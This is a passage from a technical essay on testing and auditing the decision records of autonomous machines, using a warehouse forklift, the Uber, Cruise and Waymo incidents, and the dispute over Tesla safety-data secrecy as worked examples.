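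The outputs of small networks on embedded chips can be easier to reproduce. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran an image classifier on four small computers with three types of ARM processor. When they changed only the software library that did the arithmetic, the output differed for all 1,000 images, though never by enough to change the label. After they converted the network to 8-bit whole numbers, which can be added without rounding, each image's output was identical across all devices and both libraries. The result doesn't carry over to some Intel-type processors, which can cut off large intermediate values. In another test, the software accepted a request for the fast library but used the ordinary one without reporting an error. The version field should therefore record the library that ran, not the one named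 in the settings file.

Fixed timing can also increase the average delay from sensor to command. Huang and colleagues make every component read and write at set moments, and Teper and colleagues use a runtime that imposes a fixed order. In Teper's benchmark, the delay became a constant 101 milliseconds, while the average in ordinary runs ranged from 3 to 87. At 2 metres a second, the forklift would travel about 20 centimetres in 101 milliseconds. But the longest delay after start-up was about 102 milliseconds in both systems, and a stopping-distance calculation has to assume the longest delay. On these figures, fixed timing would add almost nothing to the stopping distance in the forklift's safety case.

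### Setting a tolerance

If exact equality is impractical, the assessor has to decide how large a difference to accept. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) based their limit on the purpose of the test, allowing the positions of simulated cars and pedestrians in city traffic to deviate by up to 1 centimetre. Repeated runs of the same scenario differed by up to 59 centimetres. The simulator met the limit only when the computer was at most 75% busy and the engineers ignored everything after a collision. Chance and colleagues recommend judging by the largest deviation, since an average can hide a large deviation in a single run.

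For the forklift's planner, engineers can measure the normal variation first. They run 1,000 stored frames repeatedly on several trucks in good order, under light and heavy computing load, and note the largest change in any option's score. Suppose this is 0.002, and they allow 0.003. Two scores that can each move by 0.003 can change places only if they are within 0.006 of each other. The replay rule is then:

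- Every score must be within 0.003 of the recorded one.
- The same option must win, unless the recorded scores of the two options were within 0.006 of each other.

In the stop beside the rack, "carry on" scored 0.81 and "slow to 1 m/s" scored 0.64, so a replay that chose to slow down would fail. If the scores had been 0.641 and 0.640, either choice would pass, and the supervisor should be told that the two options were nearly tied. *MarginGate* (2026) supports treating near ties separately. In two language models, batching rarely changed the chosen token, and it did so where the top two tokens had nearly equal scores. Rechecking the 15–19% of steps with the smallest gaps was enough to make the output repeatable.

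A wide tolerance can hide real faults. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) checks whether a company is running a language model as promised by recomputing its outputs with the same random seed. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, and a set of outputs from trusted hardware determines how much difference to accept. Using 300 tokens of output, the method reliably detects a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. But when the trusted set for one model combined outputs from two types of GPU, the normal variation became wide enough to make a slight change in the randomness setting hard to detect. The forklift's manufacturer should therefore set a separate tolerance for each type of onboard computer.

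For the safety module, any difference is a failure, because its verdict follows from a short calculation on a few recorded numbers.

### Counterfactual replay

A planner's replay can match its record even when the recorded reason is false, because a replay compares only actions and scores. For the third step, engineers take a recorded scene, remove the factor that the record gives as decisive, and run the planner again. If that factor is a worker, they have to remove the worker from both the camera image and the scanner data, since otherwise the sensors would disagree and the run would test something else. As a control, they also run the planner with only something irrelevant removed, such as a box on a high shelf, to check that the editing itself doesn't change the action.

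Suppose the forklift slowed to 1 m/s and the recorded reason is "person ahead", but it still slows when the engineers remove the person from the scene. Either the record is wrong or something else in the scene was enough on its own to slow the forklift. To find out which, the engineers look for another possible cause and test all four combinations, with the person and that cause each present or absent. In the first case below, the other possible cause is a yellow wet-floor sign, and in the second it is a tall load on the forks.

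| Person | Second factor | Case 1: wet-floor sign | Case 2: tall load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Slows | Slows |
| Removed | Present | Slows | Slows |
| Present | Removed | Carries on | Slows |
| Removed | Removed | Carries on | Carries on |

In case 1, the action depends entirely on the sign. Without the sign, the planner would have driven on towards the worker, so the record is wrong and the planner has a dangerous fault. In case 2, either the person or the load is enough to make the truck slow down. The stated reason is true but incomplete, and the record should list both. An assessor who tested only the removal of the person would have reached the same verdict in both cases.

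If the engineers find no second factor, the scene counts as a failure. Sixty scenes without a failure support the claim that fewer than 5% of similar scenes have an unexplained reason. Each type of reason needs its own 60 scenes, because a planner may report people correctly but loads incorrectly.

Some records contain more precise predictions. Temel's framework stores conditions such as "would slow if the distance were at least 2 metres". The published evaluation counted these conditions as present but did not test them. Engineers can test this example by moving the worker to 1.9 metres and then to 2.1. The robot should stop in the first scene and slow down in the second. For a condition on an internal value, such as "would continue if the collision risk were below 0.2", setting the risk to 0.1 in the software tests only the final comparison, so engineers should also find a realistic scene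 that produces a risk of 0.1.

Counterfactual replay tests one decision at a time. If the edited scene makes the forklift slow down, its position a second later will differ from the recording, and the remaining frames will no longer show what its cameras would see. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) took this limit into account when comparing checks on software agents' actions. It replayed the checks on stored proposals, which stayed the same whichever check was used, and ran a separate experiment for cases in which the agent received new evidence and proposed again. Engineers need a simulator or a test track to see what would happen after the forklift's decision changes.

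### Fault injection

The first three steps test the record against the controller, and the fourth tests whether the record is useful to an investigator. One team plants a known fault, drives the truck on a closed track with dummies, and gives the records to an engineer who had no part in the preparation. The engineer has to name the faulty component or report that there is no fault.

| Planted fault | Evidence in the record |
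|---|---|
| Safety margin cut from 0.3 m to 0.2 m | Settings differ from the approved ones |
| Old planner installed under the new version's label | Checksum of the network doesn't match the label |
| Camera stuck on one image | Successive frames are identical while the truck moves |
| Weak brakes | Truck slows less than the command requires |
| Planner executes its second choice | Chosen option doesn't have the highest score |
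| "Person ahead" shown for every stop | Scene estimate contains no person |

The fifth fault resembles a real one. Karvonen and colleagues recount that a bug kept models at the AI company Anthropic from selecting the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Such a bug would be hard to find from a record of the final choice alone, but can be seen at once if the record also contains the scores.

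The untouched runs are necessary because an engineer who expects a fault every time will find one even when none was planted. Zheng and colleagues took a similar precaution in their simulated tests. When they made a data source stale, the hidden change was dangerous only half the time, so recognising the type of fault wasn't enough to know the answer. The planted faults should also vary in size. A dead camera is easy to find, so brakes that have lost a tenth of their force are a better test.

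Twenty faults is a small sample. If the engineer identifies 18 of them, the result shows with 95% confidence only that such an engineer would find at least 72% of similar faults. The faults the engineer misses are often more useful than the score. If nobody can distinguish a dirty scanner from an obstacle, for example, the manufacturer knows which field to add to the trace.

### Integrity

Loss of records is the simpler danger to test. The assessor cuts the forklift's power in the middle of a stop, fills the disk, and pulls out the storage unit's cable. After the power cut, at most the last record may be missing, because the forklift must never lose two in a row.

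Alteration is harder to detect, because the people with access to the log may be the ones with a reason to change it. An ordinary checksum inside a record reveals accidental damage, but someone who edits the record can recalculate it. A hash chain links the records together. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from data in such a way that nobody can practicably construct different data with the same code. Each record $r_k$ gets a code that also depends on the code before it:

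$$h_k = H(r_k, h_{k-1})$$

Changing one old record changes every later code. A forger with full control of the truck could still recalculate the whole chain or cut off its end. The truck should therefore send its latest code and cycle number to an outside party, such as an insurer, every minute, so that tampering with anything older than a minute can be detected. At 32 bytes a record, the chain adds about 55 megabytes to each day's 3.5 gigabytes of decision records.

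*Faramesh* (2026), a control system for software agents, combines this kind of linking with the rule that a record must contain everything needed to replay the decision. The forklift's raw sensor data take up too much space to include, but its records can contain a hash of each frame. An investigator who finds a frame in an archive can then confirm that it is the original.

To test the protection, the assessor secretly deletes one record, swaps two, changes a distance, and replaces a camera frame. The manufacturer's checking program has to report all four.

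Finally, someone other than the manufacturer writes a small program that recalculates the logged decisions. For the stop beside the rack, it reads a free distance of 1.4 metres, calculates that the truck needed 1.5 metres, and confirms that the safety module was right to replace the proposal. It also checks that the planner's choice had the highest score. Zheng and colleagues audited their software agents in a similar way. One audit rebuilt the information available at each decision and required that it lead to the same choice of checks. Another recomputed 900 sampled entries and all the published rates, and found no mismatch. Such audits can also find ordinary mistakes. A second analysis of the mobile robot's logs corrected the number of decisions made by the fast rule-based route from 72 to 74 out of 82.

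Recalculation confirms only that the logged numbers are consistent. If the scanner reported 1.4 metres when the true distance was 0.9, every program that uses the scanner's number will still match the log. Zheng and colleagues found that when two different AI models checked proposals against the same outdated data, both approved 82% of the unsafe ones. When one of the models had an independent source, the figure fell to 7%. The assessor should therefore compare some logged distances with measurements from a tape measure or a ceiling camera. The study didn't test forgery, so it doesn't show how well these audits would work against someone who falsifies the inputs before the truck records them.

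### What a pass leaves open

Suppose the forklift's planner slows down for yellow vests, and its record gives "yellow vest ahead" as the reason. The records are complete and replay correctly. Removing the vest changes the action, an outside engineer can follow the log, and nobody has tampered with it. The forklift passes all five steps but will still drive towards a visitor in a blue jacket without slowing down. To reject this reason, the assessor has to compare it with the requirement to slow down near people.

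A pass also does not show that the planner will handle new situations in the same way, because all the samples come from scenes that somebody recorded or staged. Zheng and colleagues tuned a set of checks to allow unsafe actions in at most 5% of tasks, and the checks met that target on new tasks with familiar kinds of fault. When they left one kind of fault out of the tuning, the rate of unsafe actions for that kind reached 26%. A planner that gave correct reasons in 60 scenes with people on foot may give a false reason in a scene with someone on a ladder.

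A pass applies only to the version tested. After retraining the planner, the manufacturer has to repeat the replay and counterfactual tests, because the new network may select actions on a different basis. The manufacturer also has to repeat the completeness and integrity tests after changing the recorder or its storage, even if the planner is the same.

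## Using traces to investigate an incident and check a repair

Once a decision record has passed these tests, investigators can use it to find out what caused an incident and whether a repair removed the cause. The best public examples come from automated cars, because the companies and authorities have published much of what the cars recorded.

### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the system's data:

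| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Carries on |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Carries on |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Carries on |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Carries on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Carries on |
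| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Carries on |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Carries on |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm, plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

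By 1.5 seconds before impact, the car had slowed slightly for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to the woman.

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane, and treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the woman's history of movement even though the sensors followed her until the crash. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane instead of crossing it.

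The timeline separates three faults:

- **Perception:** the system never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, and its label kept changing.
- **Action selection:** because the software discarded her earlier positions, carrying on appeared safe, and the planner kept choosing it. Even with the wrong labels, those positions would have shown something moving towards the car's lane. The rule lies on the border with perception, but engineers could change it without retraining the recognition software.
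- **Emergency handling:** the system suppressed braking for one second after it detected the emergency, and didn't brake hard afterwards.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path but gave the operator no warning. If hard braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car would brake hard. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

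A rough calculation shows how much each fault mattered. When the system detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 m/s² per second.

| Change | Estimated speed at impact |
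|---|---|
| None | 39 mph (recorded) |
| No suppression | 35 mph |
| No suppression, and braking builds up at the later limit | 23 mph |
| Correct prediction and braking from 4 seconds before impact | None: braking at less than 3 m/s² would stop the car in time |

These estimates do not include the slowing for the turn or any braking delay. They suggest that removing the suppression alone would have helped little, although the suppression is the most striking fault in the timeline.

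Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence for the new version as a whole, though Uber ran the test itself. The version contained several changes, so the result doesn't show which ones caused the improvement.

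Two other protections failed. Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, it prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB determined that her distraction by her phone was the probable cause and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. She had told investigators that she was using the driving system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before it.

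Outcome data would have given little warning that the software couldn't predict the path of someone crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car, and none of the 37 suggested this flaw.

The records also left gaps. Because of a slight communication delay, NTSB couldn't tell whether the gradual slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. NTSB attributed the failure to recognise a pedestrian to a design that didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. That design doesn't explain why the label alternated between vehicle, bicycle and other, and the timeline lists the labels without the reasons for them.

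### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Then it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise published the technical review in January 2024, together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. They explain the second movement as follows:

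1. The software placed the woman at the side of the car at the moment of impact, when she was in front of it.
2. It therefore classified the collision as a side impact.
3. After a side impact of this kind, the car was designed to pull over out of traffic. It should have stayed where it was.
4. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise that a person was under the car.
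5. The car could have travelled up to 100 feet (30 metres) to pull over. It stopped earlier because it detected an imbalance among its wheels.

The car pulled over as a fallback, which is often the right choice because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. If the log had contained only "collision detected" and "pull-over started", the safety function would have appeared to work properly. The mistake is visible in how the system classified the collision.

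The incident would have appeared in crash statistics as a single pedestrian injury in a collision that another driver started. Those statistics would also have been unlikely to reveal the fault earlier. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, before the repair, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver, and at those rates a fleet has a 61–95% chance of covering that distance without such a collision.

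Any of three changes would have prevented the dragging: locating the woman correctly, staying put after any collision with a person (provided the software detected that it had hit one), or reliably checking for someone under the car. None would have prevented the first impact. Investigators also can't determine from the car's data how much of her injury came from the human driver's car, the Cruise car's impact or the dragging, because that is a medical question.

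### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove round the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of the incident from the media. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the manoeuvre and opens an investigation.

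Waymo explained the problem in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* in December 2025. Its cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, so a car waiting for a school bus would drive on if its software concluded that it was in the way. The cars had this feature before the problem appeared, but a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. The new predictions led some cars to conclude that they were blocking the bus.

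The cause was therefore a combination of an old rule and a new prediction method. An engineer who reviewed only the rules would have found nothing new, and one who tested only the predictions might not have thought of school buses. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a bus with active signals took priority over clearing the road. The update also included other improvements around school buses.

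NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

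A bystander would have seen both cars stop for a bus and then pass it too early. According to Waymo's filing, the type of software in the Atlanta car could prioritize clearing the road over waiting. The Austin car received a wrong answer about whether it had to wait, and changing the software's priorities would not correct that answer. Injury statistics would have missed both incidents because there were no collisions.

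The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incident. Its preliminary account doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No", what the assistant could see, or whether the car's software had recognised the signals. Depending on the answers, the repair might be better video, a clearer question, more training for assistants, or a rule that prevents one person's "No" from releasing a car that has detected a stop arm.

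### From the record to the cause

The three cases suggest a method that also works for a warehouse truck. Suppose the forklift is travelling at 2 m/s on a wet floor. A worker stands half hidden behind a rack for a second and then steps out 1.45 metres ahead. The safety module orders a stop at once, but the truck hits the worker at 0.8 m/s. The investigation might proceed like this:

1. Establish the order of events and the versions that were running. Save the raw sensor data before the recorder overwrites it.
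2. Walk back from the brakes and list every candidate cause, including the people and the floor. For each one, write down what the record should contain if that cause is real.
3. Cross off the candidates that the record contradicts. If the settings match the approved ones, nobody reduced the safety margin.
4. Replay the incident with each remaining candidate changed, one at a time, using a simulator for the truck's motion after the change.
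5. Change candidates in pairs if no single change prevents the accident, or if one change seems to have no effect.
6. Separate what triggered the action from what failed to stop it.

With braking of 1.6 m/s² on the wet floor, 2 m/s² on a dry one and the usual delay of 0.2 seconds, the replays give these results:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Hits the worker at 0.8 m/s |
| The planner recognises the half-hidden worker and slows to 1 m/s | Stops 94 cm short |
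| The floor is dry | Stops 5 cm short |
| The safety module calculates with the wet-floor braking figure | Hits the worker at 0.8 m/s |
| The truck is limited to 1.8 m/s on wet floors | Stops 8 cm short |

The third change, correcting the module's braking figure, would not have prevented this accident, although many engineers would try it first because the figure was wrong. The module ordered the stop as soon as the scanner detected the worker, so a better figure couldn't have made it act sooner. The manufacturer should still correct the figure, since it matters for obstacles that the scanner detects from further away. To prevent this accident, the truck has to approach the rack more slowly or recognise the worker earlier.

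Here the planner's choice to carry on triggered the accident, and the weaker braking on the wet floor defeated the protection. The same division applies to the road cases:

| Case | What triggered the action | What failed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Predictions that the woman would stay out of the car's path | Suppressed braking, deactivated Volvo system, distracted operator |
| Cruise | A frontal collision classified as a side impact | No recognition of the person under the car |
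| Waymo, the recall | A conclusion that the car was blocking the bus | A rule that ranked clearing the road above waiting |
| Waymo, 12 January | A wrong answer from a remote assistant | Still under investigation |

Investigators need both columns because a repair to the trigger makes dangerous proposals rarer, while a repair to the protection also helps with triggers that nobody has discovered yet. If Uber had corrected only its path prediction, some other mistake could still have led to an emergency in which the car suppressed its brakes.

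Sometimes the record doesn't show which of two causes led to an incident. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways 13 times. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports the company's explanation that the software put avoiding other hazards first, didn't recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a fault in action selection and the second a fault in perception, but the explanation doesn't specify which applied to each incident. According to Waymo (2026), the company restricted freeway driving while the causes were unknown. It began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June. Such a restriction is sensible because it works whichever cause is real. The forklift's manufacturer could limit the truck to walking pace near racks for the same reason.

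### Whether the repair worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and that NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had counted happened after Waymo finished installing the November 2025 update. A count of incidents can't by itself prove that the repair failed.

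Comparing the number of incidents before and after the update can mislead, partly because the periods differ in length. Waymo dates the faulty behaviour to a release that most of its cars received in mid-September 2025, so only about two months passed before the update was complete. The period afterwards included the rest of the school year. Even if the repair prevented most incidents, more could occur after the update than before it.

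The date of a violation can also mislead investigators about which software a car was running. The school district, Austin ISD (2025), counted 19 violations by late November, five of them after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. But the rollout began that day and lasted until the 17th, so some of the cars involved in those five violations may not have had the update yet. Investigators can tell only from the software version in each car's record.

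By mid-January the district's total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more in about eight weeks, of which five or six were school weeks because of holidays. At the earlier average of 1.5 a week, there would have been about eight more. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the repair may have partly worked or had no effect.

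The most important gap is the path to each action. Suppose, with made-up figures, that investigators have sorted every incident by cause:

| Path to the action | Before the update, in 20,000 bus encounters | After the update, in 120,000 bus encounters | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car moves to stop blocking the bus | 16 | 3 | 97% lower |
| A remote assistant gives a wrong answer | 4 | 24 | None |
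| All incidents | 20 | 27 | 78% lower |

The update almost eliminated the fault it was meant to repair, even though most of these incidents happened after it. The company should therefore keep the update and turn its attention to remote assistance. The totals would be the same if all 27 later incidents had instead followed the first path, but the rate for that path would have fallen by only 72%, and engineers would have to work on the original repair again.

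NHTSA has asked for the information needed to do so. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to supply, among other things:

- the exact software version in the car at the time of each incident;
- the time at which a driverless car requested remote assistance, and video of the assistant's involvement;
- the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, synchronised with the video;
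- a brief explanation of the decisions that led to each possible violation, with further views of perception and planning if the video doesn't make the behaviour clear;
- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

The last item supplies the encounters in the table's column headings, and the others make it possible to fill in the rows. According to the filing, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the new query is also meant to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". Opening a query doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed.

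Waymo has some evidence in its favor. It said in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody noticing the violation and reporting it. In January, Waymo said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that it was confident they did so better than human drivers. It also cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Comparing the two would require the number of encounters for each.

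The forklift's manufacturer can check its repair in two stages. Before release, engineers replay every recorded incident of the same type on the old version with only the repair added. Uber's rerun combined several changes, so it couldn't isolate the effect of any one. After release, the engineers sort new incidents by path and compare each path's rate per encounter between versions. Investigators have to assign paths by the same rules before and after the repair, preferably without knowing which version was running. Otherwise they may be tempted to attribute every awkward new incident to a different cause.

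### Who gets to see the records

All of this depends on access to data that the company under investigation usually holds. In the Tempe case, Uber gave NTSB a summary and a playback, and its chief of staff served in the group that investigated the automation. That helped NTSB understand a system that nobody outside Uber knew well. NTSB also compared the car's recorded motion with data from Volvo's separate control modules, and the two matched. But the Volvo modules did not record how Uber's software classified the woman, so the labels in the timeline depend on Uber's data.

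According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian when they met regulators the day after the accident. They planned to let the video show this and did not mention it themselves, but a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the whole recording. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

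NHTSA can compel answers, and its request to Waymo warned of penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, but the public doesn't necessarily see those answers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the filing for the new query marks the manufacturer's count and the total number of incidents as confidential. Outsiders can read that "a majority" came after the repair but can't work out how many. In the Austin incident, the bus's own cameras gave investigators evidence that didn't come from Waymo.

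A European dispute over secrecy concerns a system's approval rather than an accident. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive human driver, and then sought EU-wide approval for it. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that RDW won't disclose how it evaluated the system or release its test documents.

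RDW says it is obliged to protect manufacturers' information. It denies withholding anything at Tesla's request and says it decides for itself what counts as a trade secret. It also says it did not rely on Tesla's statistics and tested the system on closed tracks and public roads. Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." Regulators in six other European countries also told Reuters that trade secrets prevented them from releasing data on the system.

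Tesla didn't answer Reuters' questions. In an April 2025 email, a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and said Tesla couldn't provide more information until the matter was clear. As this email suggests, the best argument for confidentiality is that a regulator that can't promise it may learn less. Competitors could also benefit from detailed test reports.

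Critics think RDW is withholding far too much on the grounds of trade secrecy. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds who has helped to draft European rules on automated driving, sees no reason to keep details of the tests and the system's performance secret. Frank Mutze of the European Transport Safety Council objects that the public has to trust that the authorities "have done their homework". The Norwegian road authority has seen some of RDW's data and says that Tesla's published figures differ from it and make the system look safer. People who can see only Tesla's figures therefore have less reliable information.

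The critics have the better case on test methods and results. RDW hasn't explained how its conclusions about performance could reveal a commercial secret, and a list of scenarios with the number of failures in each wouldn't disclose how the software works. NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash gives the label, prediction and response at each moment without publishing any of Uber's code. RDW has a stronger case for withholding design documents and raw sensor data. A full test report on a product on sale is also more useful to competitors than a few seconds of data from an experimental car. Independent experts not chosen by Tesla could examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

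A warehouse company that buys the forklift should secure access to the decision data in the purchase contract, since the Machinery Regulation gives it no right to that data. The contract can require the manufacturer to preserve the records after an incident and hand them over within a fixed number of days, with the software needed to read them. It can also name an outside engineer who may replay the decisions under a confidentiality agreement, and give the injured worker's representative a right to see the findings. Ceiling cameras at the busiest crossings would give the company some evidence of its own.
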